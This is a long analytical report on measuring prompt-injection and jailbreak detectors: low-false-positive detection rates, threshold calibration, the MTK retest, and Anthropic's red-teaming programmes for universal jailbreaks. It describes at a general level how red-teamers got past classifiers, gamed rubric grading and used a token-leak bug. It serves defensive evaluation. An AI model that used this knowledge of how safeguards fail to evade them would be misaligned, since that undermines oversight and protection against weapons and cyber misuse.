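| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

PIGuard, which gave the same scores as Li and Liu's detector InjecGuard on every input in the study, ranked first of the 15 detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. Liu compared the full rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. With only 15 detectors, the rankings on the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, could still be moderately related, but a buyer could not rely on that.

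PIGuard's published training data explains much of this. It includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, with emails, tables and code like those in the test. Liu tested only attack strings that were absent from that data, so the 95.1% does not come from memorised attacks. The training data also includes 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those with attacks it had not. The second figure covers only nine different attacks, but there is no sign that training on an attack helped when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

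The Horizon-Labs results support the same conclusion. Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the parts of its training data that contain injections into documents or tool outputs. Those parts contain other injections of that kind, which suggests that a detector can do well on a new source when it has trained on attacks of the same form. The benefit has limits, since Horizon-Labs scored 37.7% on BIPIA.

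Newly written attacks can also lower scores, though it is harder to tell why. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared safety classifiers on 1,300 public prompts and 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, was 57.2 points less accurate on the new prompts, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 points less accurate. The study suggests that some models may have been trained on the public prompts. But the new prompts would probably be harder even for a model trained on neither set, because they hide their purpose in a plausible context, whereas the public ones are openly harmful.

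### The limits of LODO

A LODO result depends on which datasets are in the collection. If two of them are alike, leaving one out changes little, because the classifier can learn the same thing from the other. Fomin measured this by leaving out whole categories of attack. With AdvBench and HarmBench both missing from the training data, accuracy on the harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. LODO can therefore overestimate how well a detector will handle an entirely new type of attack. It can also underestimate how well a detector will work in a product, if a dataset that lowers the average looks nothing like the traffic the product receives. Wrong labels will also count against a detector under LODO, as in any other test.

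The attacks in a LODO test are also fixed. A detector that scores as well on LODO as in cross-validation could still fail against an attacker who revises their attacks after seeing which ones are blocked. Fomin says LODO needs to be combined with tests against such attackers.

LODO requires training a new classifier for each dataset left out, so it evaluates a method of building detectors rather than a finished detector. Developers can run it on their own methods. Goehausen and Sousa did so for Gate and also checked for near-duplicate prompts, although their main results come from ordinary cross-validation. A customer cannot run LODO on a detector that someone else has trained. The customer could instead look for a benchmark that is absent from the detector's training data, but only two of the 15 detectors Liu tested had enough published training data to check. Liu advises testing detectors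 on outputs from the agent's own tools.

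## How many attacks are caught when false alarms must be rare?

Most of what people send to a chatbot or an email assistant is harmless, so a detector with a low false-positive rate (FPR) can still raise many more false alarms than true ones. If a product receives one million prompts, 1,000 of which are attacks, a detector that catches 95% of the attacks raises 950 true alarms. The FPR is the share of the 999,000 harmless prompts that it also flags.

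| FPR | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 49,950 | About 2% |
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | About 9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | About 49% |

If attacks make up a share π of all prompts, the share of alarms that are real is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

For half of the alarms to be real, the FPR has to fall to about π × TPR, which is just under 0.1% here. Precision is much higher on a typical test set because a much larger share of its prompts are attacks. With equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, the same detector would have a precision of 95% at an FPR of 5%.

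Agents need an even lower FPR, because a single task can involve many inputs. Liu counted a harmless AgentDojo task as blocked if a detector flagged any of its tool outputs. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs, which would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks. One of the flagged outputs only confirmed a password update. If false alarms are independent, a detector with an FPR of 1% would still block about 18% of harmless tasks that have 20 tool outputs each.

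### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC, the chance that a random attack outscores a random benign prompt, is also the average TPR over every possible FPR from 0% to 100%:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR(f) df

where TPR(f) is the TPR at an FPR of f. FPRs below 1% are only a hundredth of that range, so they hardly affect the average. A detector that caught no attacks at FPRs up to 5%, and every attack above that, would have an AUROC of 0.95. In the million-prompt example, it would catch nothing until it had also flagged about 50,000 harmless prompts.

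*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities on 47,611 examples from four injection benchmarks. It compared GPT-5.5 prompted as a judge, two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, and Jev, a commercial model trained to output probabilities for automated decisions.

| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as a judge | 0.897 | 8.4% |
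| Jev | 0.871 | 12.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.757 | 1.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (smaller version) | 0.714 | 0.9% |

The judge had the best AUROC but caught fewer attacks than Jev at a 1% false positive rate. These low detection rates may not carry over to other data, because 86% of the attacks came from BIPIA and 97% of the benign prompts came from PIDS-Bench, which includes deliberately difficult ones. The results therefore mostly measure how well each detector separates BIPIA attacks from PIDS-Bench benign prompts.

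A company could accept a weak first detector if that detector sent uncertain cases to a better one. Lan and colleagues tested this with the GPT-5.5 judge as the second detector. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, each of the other detectors had to send the judge more than 91% of all inputs, and the combined system still flagged between 41% and 46% of benign prompts. The judge's threshold explains much of this false alarm rate. The researchers had chosen it to avoid missing attacks, and it flagged 98.6% of the benign prompts used to set it.

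### PromptShield and the case for low FPRs

*PromptShield*, which Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues published in January 2025, was an early attempt to judge injection detectors by how many attacks they catch at a low false positive rate (FPR). Its benchmark combines text from applications, some of it containing injections, with ordinary chatbot conversations. The researchers count the conversations as benign because users are unlikely to inject instructions into their own chats. They trained a detector on one part of the benchmark and compared it with five existing detectors on about 24,000 examples from another part.

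| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught at an FPR of 1% | Attacks caught at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield (based on Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |
| PromptShield (based on DeBERTa) | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 2.1% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.646 | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0.0% |

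The two PromptShield versions have similar AUROCs, but at an FPR of 1% the larger one catches more than twice as many attacks. Among the older detectors, Prompt Guard has the best AUROC, but InjecGuard catches more attacks at an FPR of 1%. Even with an AUROC of 0.998, reducing false alarms means missing more attacks. In the million-prompt example, the larger PromptShield version would catch 948 attacks with 9,990 false alarms, or 653 attacks with 999 false alarms.

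Prompt Guard did far worse on the PromptShield benchmark than on Meta's own data, where Meta reported that it caught 71% of attacks at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of the benchmark's attacks with an FPR of 2.9%. Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to bring the FPR down to about 1%.

The comparison favours PromptShield because it was trained on data from the same benchmark. The training and test prompts came from different datasets, but the researchers built many of the attacks in both with the same methods, changing only the linking phrases. They also chose every detector's threshold using the test data. They acknowledge that they should have used separate validation data, since someone deploying a detector has no access to the test set. The figures at very low FPRs also depend on few examples. The test set contained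 fewer than 24,000 benign prompts, so the lowest rate they tried, 0.05%, corresponds to fewer than 12 false alarms.

Liu's later tests support the criticism of the older detectors. At an FPR of 1%, the original Prompt Guard caught 9.5% of the injections in AgentDojo and 2.9% of those in τ-bench. The second version of ProtectAI's detector caught 0.5% and 10.1%, respectively. Liu did not test PromptShield's own detector, so these results do not show whether its 94.8% detection rate would hold on other data. Chennabasappa and colleagues used the same measure in May 2025, when they reported Prompt Guard 2's detection rate at an FPR of 1%.

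### How developers set a threshold

To aim for a particular FPR, a developer runs the detector on a calibration set of benign prompts and picks a threshold that only the desired share of them exceeds. If C is the calibration set, s(x) the score of prompt x and α the target FPR, the threshold is

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C})

where Q₁₋α is the score below which a share 1 − α of the calibration prompts fall. With 200 prompts and a target of 5%, about ten prompts score above the threshold.

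A small calibration set makes the result unreliable even if later traffic has the same distribution. *PVDetector* (2026), which proposes an injection detector for single-purpose agents, sets thresholds for an FPR of at most 1% using 100 benign queries, so at most one query can exceed the threshold. If exactly one does, there is about a 40% chance that the true FPR is above 2%. A developer aiming for 0.1% would need at least 1,000 benign prompts to allow even one false alarm, and many more for a stable estimate.

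A larger calibration set does not help if its prompts differ from the traffic the detector will receive. Jacob and colleagues set a threshold for an FPR of 0.05% on application text and then used it on chatbot conversations. The FPR on the conversations was 0.06% for a detector trained on conversations, but 0.32% for one that was not. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes the same problem in detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. When the type of prompt changed, the triggered inputs still stood out from the clean ones, but the average and spread of the clean scores changed, so the old threshold no longer gave the intended FPR.

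A detector that rarely flags ordinary prose can still raise many false alarms on other text an agent reads. In Liu's tests at default thresholds, the second version of ProtectAI's detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged only 0.6% and 0.0% of the same tool outputs. However, *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long documents, reports that Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged 41% of résumés, 75% of papers submitted for review and 95% of emails to be summarised. These rates may be higher because long documents contain more text that might look suspicious, but the two studies may also have run the detector differently.

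The share of attacks missed can change just as much. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for ProtectAI's detector and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, targeting a 1% false-positive rate on deepset's benign prompts. With those thresholds fixed, the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97% across detectors and types of attack. The detectors gave the missed attacks an average attack probability of 1% or less, so a slightly lower threshold would recover few of them.

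Biswas also shows that calibration error, a common check on a detector's probabilities, can hide these misses. It measures the gap between those probabilities and how often attacks actually occur. If a detector gives a probability near zero to m attacks among N inputs, those attacks add at most m/N to the error. A detector that gave every one of the million prompts a probability of zero would miss all 1,000 attacks but have a calibration error of only 0.001. In one of Biswas's tests, where attacks were 7% of the inputs, Prompt Guard 2 had an error of 0.062 overall and 0.907 on the attacks alone.

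### MTK's claims and a retest

A detector called MTK shows how much a strong result can depend on the calibration set. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, introduced it in June 2026. They are a different team from the one behind JailGuard. MTK works in three steps:

1. It stores a language model's activations for 800 benign and 800 harmful prompts, called the reference bank.
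2. For each new prompt, it sorts the stored prompts by how similar their activations are, separately at each layer of the model. It records the average position of the ten most similar benign prompts.
3. An anomaly detector, fitted only to benign prompts, scores how unusual this sequence of positions is.

The idea is that a benign prompt resembles other benign prompts at every layer, while a jailbreak resembles harmful prompts at some layers and benign ones at others.

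The team tested MTK on four language models and ten types of jailbreak. Its mean AUROC was 0.940, and it beat seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and jailbreak type. According to the abstract, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 5% on benign prompts, and it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

The 95% figure covers only one type of attack, GCG. The test took its ordinary benign prompts from Dolly and its harmless but suspicious-sounding ones from OR-Bench. MTK's false positive rate may be low partly because its reference bank also contains prompts from both datasets.

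In a further test on GCG, Zhang and colleagues report that MTK caught 93% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. Its reported precision at the 1% rate was 0.99, meaning 99% of its alarms were real, because half of the test prompts were attacks. At the same rate in the million-prompt example, where attacks are much rarer, only about 7% of its alarms would be real.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, retested MTK in November 2026 on the same four language models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. They used the twelve attack families in MTK's public release, which splits one of the original ten types into three. They also tested three other detectors that read a model's internals:

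- GradSafe, which uses the model's gradients
- HiddenDetect, which compares activations with a pattern associated with refusals
- a linear probe trained on the prompts in MTK's reference bank

A perplexity filter, which reads only the text, served as a simple baseline.

The retest first came close to the original result under similar conditions. With a threshold set on 200 Dolly prompts, MTK caught 92.9% of GCG attacks on Llama 2, and its FPR on other Dolly prompts was close to the intended 5%. Tehabsim and colleagues then applied the same kind of threshold to real users' chatbot messages from ToxicChat, where MTK's FPR ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across the four models.

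They also set new thresholds on ToxicChat, which brought the FPR back to about 5%. The table shows how this changed detection on Llama 2, averaged over the twelve attack families.

| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat with the Dolly threshold | Attacks caught with the Dolly threshold | Attacks caught with the ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
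| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

With the Dolly threshold, MTK looks much better than GradSafe, but it also flags three times as many harmless messages. When both detectors are set for a 5% false-alarm rate on real messages, GradSafe catches more attacks.

The extra false alarms occur because Dolly prompts get lower scores than real messages do. This is partly because MTK and the probe have Dolly prompts among their reference data. Chance does not explain the extra false alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that a threshold based on 200 prompts could give an FPR of up to about 9% by chance, and most detector-model combinations exceeded that. When they set MTK's threshold on an equally small sample of ToxicChat messages, the FPR was lower than with Dolly. The Dolly thresholds also failed on WildChat,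 where the FPR exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations. Thresholds set on one collection of real conversations worked better on the other, though not perfectly.

At a target FPR of 1%, none of the four detectors that read a model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. The table gives the average detection rate, with the average AUROC in brackets.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
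|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% (0.935) | 17.4% (0.962) | 16.0% (0.943) | 36.9% (0.912) |
| GradSafe | 22.0% (0.937) | 20.0% (0.947) | 17.8% (0.786) | 21.3% (0.806) |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% (0.893) | 1.2% (0.591) | 0.8% (0.626) | 26.8% (0.930) |
| Linear probe | 36.3% (0.950) | 41.6% (0.938) | 28.6% (0.881) | 18.8% (0.889) |
| Perplexity filter | 17.1% (0.574) | 16.0% (0.595) | 12.3% (0.588) | 8.5% (0.521) |

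MTK on Llama 3 has the highest AUROC in the table, 0.962, but catches only 17.4% of attacks. On Llama 2, the perplexity filter catches more attacks than MTK, although the filter's AUROC is not much better than guessing. The filter catches every attack in the SAA family but few in most other families.

MTK has the opposite problem with SAA. On Llama 3, its AUROC for SAA is 0.918, but at a target FPR of 5% it catches only one of the 500 prompts, a TPR of 0.002. This can happen when the attacks score higher than most benign prompts but lower than the highest-scoring few, and the threshold has to be set among those few. On Llama 2, the SAA scores are so close together that detection rises from 11.4% to 100% when the FPR goes from 5.4% to 7.6%. Lowering the threshold slightly would fix the problem there but cause more false alarms. It would not help the linear probe on Llama 3, whose AUROC for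 SAA is only 0.586.

All 500 SAA prompts contain the same harmful request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built another 850 with different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama 2, 0.7% on Llama 3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, but 99.9% on Mistral. In 9 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, at least one sizeable family other than SAA had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20% at the 5% target.

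Some of the retest's results are consistent with the MTK paper. The AUROCs are similar, and with the ToxicChat threshold MTK still caught between 87.6% and 95.2% of GCG attacks on three of the four models. On Llama 2 it caught 42.9%, but there were only 42 GCG prompts for that model. Zhang and colleagues also used ToxicChat in their main evaluation, but Tehabsim and colleagues could not repeat the threshold-setting step exactly because the released code does not include it.

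The results are weak evidence about current commercial systems, because the four language models date from 2023 and 2024. They are also a poor basis for ranking the detectors, because the researchers had to adapt GradSafe to three of the models and used an adapted version of HiddenDetect throughout. The samples were also small. With 500 benign test messages from each source, an FPR of 1% means only five false alarms. All the attacks were already public and none was adapted to evade these detectors, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

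### The effect of the reference bank

MTK's results depend on other choices besides the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether the prompts in its reference bank determine which attacks it catches. They replaced 200 of the 800 harmful prompts with prompts that resembled SAA attacks but did not appear in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They refitted the anomaly detector and reset the threshold each time, and averaged the results over three banks.

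| Model | SAA caught, ordinary replacements | SAA caught, SAA-like replacements | Other families caught, ordinary replacements | Other families caught, SAA-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100.0% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, MTK went from missing nearly all SAA attacks to catching every one, but its detection rate for other attacks fell by 6 or 7 percentage points. Llama 2 showed no such trade-off. On Mistral, MTK caught slightly fewer SAA attacks and far fewer of the others. A developer who added examples of a newly discovered attack and then tested only on that attack would not notice that the detector caught fewer attacks of other kinds.

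Part of MTK's apparent ability to recognise SAA on Llama 2 came from three prompts in the reference bank that contained formatting errors. SAA prompts often resembled these faulty prompts more than they resembled normal text. Across 50 randomly drawn banks, MTK's AUROC for SAA tended to be higher when the bank contained more of these errors (a rank correlation of 0.83), and replacing the faulty prompts with ordinary harmful ones lowered the AUROC. However, the faulty prompts had little effect on how many attacks MTK caught at the 5% target.

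The bank's contents depend on a random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. MTK's release specifies one seed for each language model. Tehabsim and colleagues compared these with about 50 seeds per model and found that the released seed had the second-best average AUROC on Llama 2 and the best on the other three. Four seeds picked at random would all rank in the top two about three times in a million. Tehabsim and colleagues don't suggest a reason, but Zhang and colleagues may have picked the best of several seeds, or adjusted other settings while using the released seeds.

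The choice of seed has little effect on the average AUROC, but it can greatly change the detection rate for a single attack family. On Mistral, detection of SAA at the 5% false-alarm target ranged from 0% to 100% across seeds, with a median of 30.3%, and the released seed gave 100%.

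## How do red-teaming programmes test for universal jailbreaks?

Developers also pay people to invent new attacks, because a detector can catch 99% of labelled attacks and still miss a universal jailbreak. They then check how many forbidden questions each attack gets the model to answer.

### From target questions to a verdict

Anthropic has published the most detail about how it does this. Its programmes for weapons-related questions follow five steps:

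1. The company chooses a fixed set of questions that the safeguard should block.
2. It gives participants access to the protected model and offers a bounty that rises with the number of questions they get answered.
3. Participants look for one strategy that works on all the questions, and submit the replies they obtained.
4. A language model grades each reply against answers from a model without safeguards.
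5. A rule about how many questions the strategy must answer, and in how much detail, decides whether it counts as universal.

The grading matters because a model can comply with a request and still give a vague or garbled answer. Sharma and colleagues, who ran the first of these programmes, collected answers from models trained to be helpful but not to refuse. They used these answers to generate a rubric for each question, which is a checklist of the information that such answers usually contain. A grading model then gave each reply a point for every item it included. Reply r to question q passed if

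s(r) ≥ ½ × s̄(q)

where s(r) is the reply's score and s̄(q) is the average score of the unprotected answers. For a harmless question about mending a bicycle puncture, the rubric might have 12 items, of which the unprotected answers include eight on average. A reply with any four of them would pass, even if it never explained how to find the hole.

A high score means that a reply resembles what an unprotected model would have written, but the information may still be wrong or insufficient. Participants also learned to exploit the grading. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports got their points mostly from very long answers, or from answers to more innocent versions of the questions. These reports probably made the safeguard look weaker than it was, although the researchers warn the rubrics could also have missed harmful answers.

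### The first Constitutional Classifiers test

The first results, from January 2025, are now mainly of historical interest. Sharma and colleagues recruited participants through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws. From 800 applications they invited 405 people to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had protected with one classifier for prompts and another for replies. They estimate that 183 participants were active, which they defined as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

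The programme used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered a top bounty of $15,000. Participants knew how the safeguard was built. For most of the programme, they could also resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's, so nobody found a universal jailbreak under the programme's rule. But nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that level. A year later, Anthropic classed any attack that obtained answers to more than five out of eight questions as a "high-risk vulnerability". All nine reports would have qualified by the same proportion. No report contained more than five answers that matched the full detail of an unrestricted model's.

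The choice of questions also affects whether a jailbreak strategy counts as universal. Only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. If a strategy must get an answer to every question, one very hard question can rule out all strategies, even if a real attacker would not need the answer. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would have to ask.

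The figure of over 3,000 hours is estimated from usage logs and some participants' self-reported hours. The central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues caution that the self-reports may have inflated these figures.

A more serious limitation is that the protected system would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. The test shows that a very strict safeguard can withstand a large group of paid attackers, but this one refused too many requests to be sold as part of a product.

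One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues did not count it because they discovered that a software error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply. This is reasonable in a test of the classifiers. A test of a whole product should count such cases, however, because a real attacker could exploit a failure in any part of the system.

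Sharma and colleagues relate these results to real harm using a simple model of a weapons project with several steps. Based on their most successful participant, they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and only partial information otherwise. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to every step of a ten-step project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They present the model only as an illustration. An attacker could retry the failed steps or find some answers elsewhere, so the real chance could be much higher.

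### An automated test and a public challenge

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* cites two results for the first generation of classifiers, neither of them from the test with 183 active participants. Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4%, and a participant in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

The fall to 4.4% comes from an automated test of a later version. Sharma and colleagues combined known jailbreaking methods with ways of altering text to produce thousands of prompts about ten chemical-weapons questions. They discarded any prompts that failed even on a model trained not to refuse. For the main result, they used 5,681 prompts built with methods they had left out of the classifiers' training data.

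This version was much more practical, since it refused only 0.38 percentage points more of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more. But the 4.4% figure comes from a fixed list of attacks, so it doesn't measure how likely a determined person is to get through. Sharma and colleagues also chose the classifiers' thresholds partly by how many jailbreaks they caught in the team's own dataset, which may have made the result look slightly better than it should.

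The universal jailbreak came from a public challenge in February 2025. The Decoder reported that someone passed all eight levels after six days, about 300,000 messages and an estimated 3,700 hours. This did not count as a universal jailbreak because that person had not used the same strategy on every level. Four people eventually passed all the levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The two programmes had different rules and participants, so their results do not contradict each other. Still, a few thousand hours without a universal jailbreak are not enough to show that none exists.

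### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues used the same protocol to compare four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026:

- The last-generation system has separate classifiers for prompts and replies, and protected Claude Sonnet 3.7.
- The exchange classifier reads each reply together with its prompt, and protected Claude Opus 4.
- The two-stage system uses a cheap exchange classifier to pick out suspicious conversations for a stronger one, and also protected Claude Opus 4.
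- The production-grade system uses a probe to pick out suspicious conversations, then combines the probe's score with a classifier's. It protected Claude Sonnet 4.5.

There were eight questions, and a reply still needed half the detail of an unprotected model to pass. The main measure is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand red-teaming queries:

rate = 1,000 × V / Q

where V is the number of attacks that answered more than five questions and Q is the number of queries. Cunningham and colleagues chose a rate because the four systems received different amounts of red-teaming. They expect a simple count of vulnerabilities, or the time taken to find the first one, to depend much more on that amount.

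| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval (not in the paper) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 | 0.050% |

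Four attacks on the last-generation system and one on the exchange classifier got answers to all eight questions. No attack on the production-grade system did. For the two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues say only that no attack got answers to all eight with detail similar to an unprotected model's, which is harder for an attacker to achieve than half the detail.

### How certain is the ranking?

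Cunningham and colleagues describe the production-grade system as the most robust of the four, but they give no error bars for the rates. The intervals in the table come from a separate calculation that treats vulnerabilities as rare, independent events following a Poisson distribution. For one observed event, the 95% limits for the expected number are 0.025 and 5.57. Dividing these by 198 thousand queries gives a range of about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the last-generation system's rate of 0.019.

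At the last-generation system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average instead of one. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, and their 14 vulnerabilities fell at random among all the queries, the production-grade system would have had at most one about 15% of the time. That probability is too high for the data to show that the production-grade system is less vulnerable.

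The evidence is stronger that the newer designs are better as a group. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the last-generation rate. If the newer designs were no better, the last-generation system would have had 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4.5% of the time.

These calculations probably understate the uncertainty, because the queries were not independent. Participants sent the production-grade system about 114 queries an hour, so many must have been follow-ups or small variations on earlier ones. One skilled participant could also have found several of the vulnerabilities.

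Finding no universal jailbreak in the production-grade system is even weaker evidence of improvement. In the last-generation system, one attack per 174,000 queries got answers to all eight questions. At that rate, a programme with 198,000 queries would find no such attack about a third of the time.

### Other differences between the tests

The four systems protected different models, and a newer model may refuse more attacks even without classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection, and the earlier data supports them. On a sample of prompts from the first programme, Sharma and colleagues found that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet to refuse lowered the attack success rate only from about 16% to 14%. Adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. But refusal training may contribute more in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is a newer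 model.

Anthropic also changed the programme before testing the two-stage and production-grade systems. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, to practise on. It raised the top bounty to $35,000, paid extra for detailed answers, and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The practice material and higher rewards should have helped attackers, which makes the lower rates more impressive.

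Other changes could have lowered the rates without any improvement in the safeguards. Participants no longer used up credits with each query, so they had less reason to limit their queries, and more queries per discovery means a lower rate. The smaller payments for less universal attacks may also have discouraged people from reporting attacks that answered six or seven questions.

The query count depends partly on the system under test. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using their access for other purposes. The filter is sensible, but a stricter classifier will refuse more queries, which could bring more users into the count and lower the rate.

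Participants' self-reported discovery times give a different ranking. The four attacks that got answers to all eight questions from the last-generation system took 27 hours to find on average, while the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The single high-risk vulnerability in the production-grade system took 30 hours, slightly less than the average of 33 for the two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no other system's first vulnerability took as long as 30 hours. However, the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to break.

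The production-grade system refused more real traffic than the exchange classifier or the two-stage system, so its lower vulnerability rate could come partly from being stricter. The refusal rates were also measured under different conditions. The production-grade system's rate comes from a month in which Anthropic ran it in the background on real traffic, while the other three rates come from each system's first week in use.

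Anthropic describes the 0.050% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87% drop from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original system. The drop is about 32% compared with the last-generation system in the newer paper. The paper also gives the share of all production queries that the system refused. Some of those queries may have been real attempts at misuse, so the rate for harmless queries could be lower than 0.050%.

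Participants in the bounty programme sent the two-stage system 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. They thank three organisations for red-teaming various versions, but do not say who found the jailbreaks. Two are government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the third is the research organisation FAR.AI. A bounty programme can show only what its participants managed with the time and tools they had, and the best-equipped attackers may not take part.

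### What counted as universal in 2026

Later in 2026, the main reports on universal jailbreaks were about cyberattacks. They include Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) and its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table compares their criteria with those of the earlier programmes.

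| Test | What an attack had to do | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, first programme | Answer all ten weapons questions at half detail | 0 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, production-grade system | Answer all eight weapons questions at half detail | 0 |
| AISI on GPT-5.5 | Obtain prohibited content for every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied | 1 |
| Anthropic on Fable 5 | Unblock most or all cyber tasks | 0 by launch |
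| Anthropic on Fable 5.1 | Reach "critical" on a severity scale that includes universality | 0 by launch |

For Fable 5, most of the testing required the model to complete tasks in a simulated environment instead of answering questions. Anthropic designed the tasks so that its earlier models could usually complete them, which makes it more likely that a failure was due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. A completed task is also better evidence of useful help than a rubric score, since a long, rambling answer would not be enough to complete the task.

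Anthropic ran a public bounty programme with Gray Swan, a company that organises red-teaming competitions. By 5 June it had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates at around 1,000 hours of work. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked on a single task, but no universal ones. However, they were attacking Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. A private competition on Fable 5 received only 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

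Anthropic acknowledges that participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. These are serious limits, because the experts who broke the two-stage system had used automated tools. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could go back and try again, completed 5% of a set of short tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards. This is good evidence of improvement against one attacker, but it measures the share of tasks completed, not whether one strategy worked on most of them.

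AISI's testers made faster progress. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, their attacks sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but before launch the testers could not reliably get it to complete long tasks. AISI was still testing at launch, and warned that these times did not measure how robust Fable 5 was compared with other models.

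The jailbreak from the first few hours might have counted as universal if the programme had required answers to questions, as Anthropic's weapons programmes did. That would depend on how many questions it worked on, and AISI's statement does not include that number. Anthropic later wrote that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak, which it described as a method that very broadly bypasses the safeguards.

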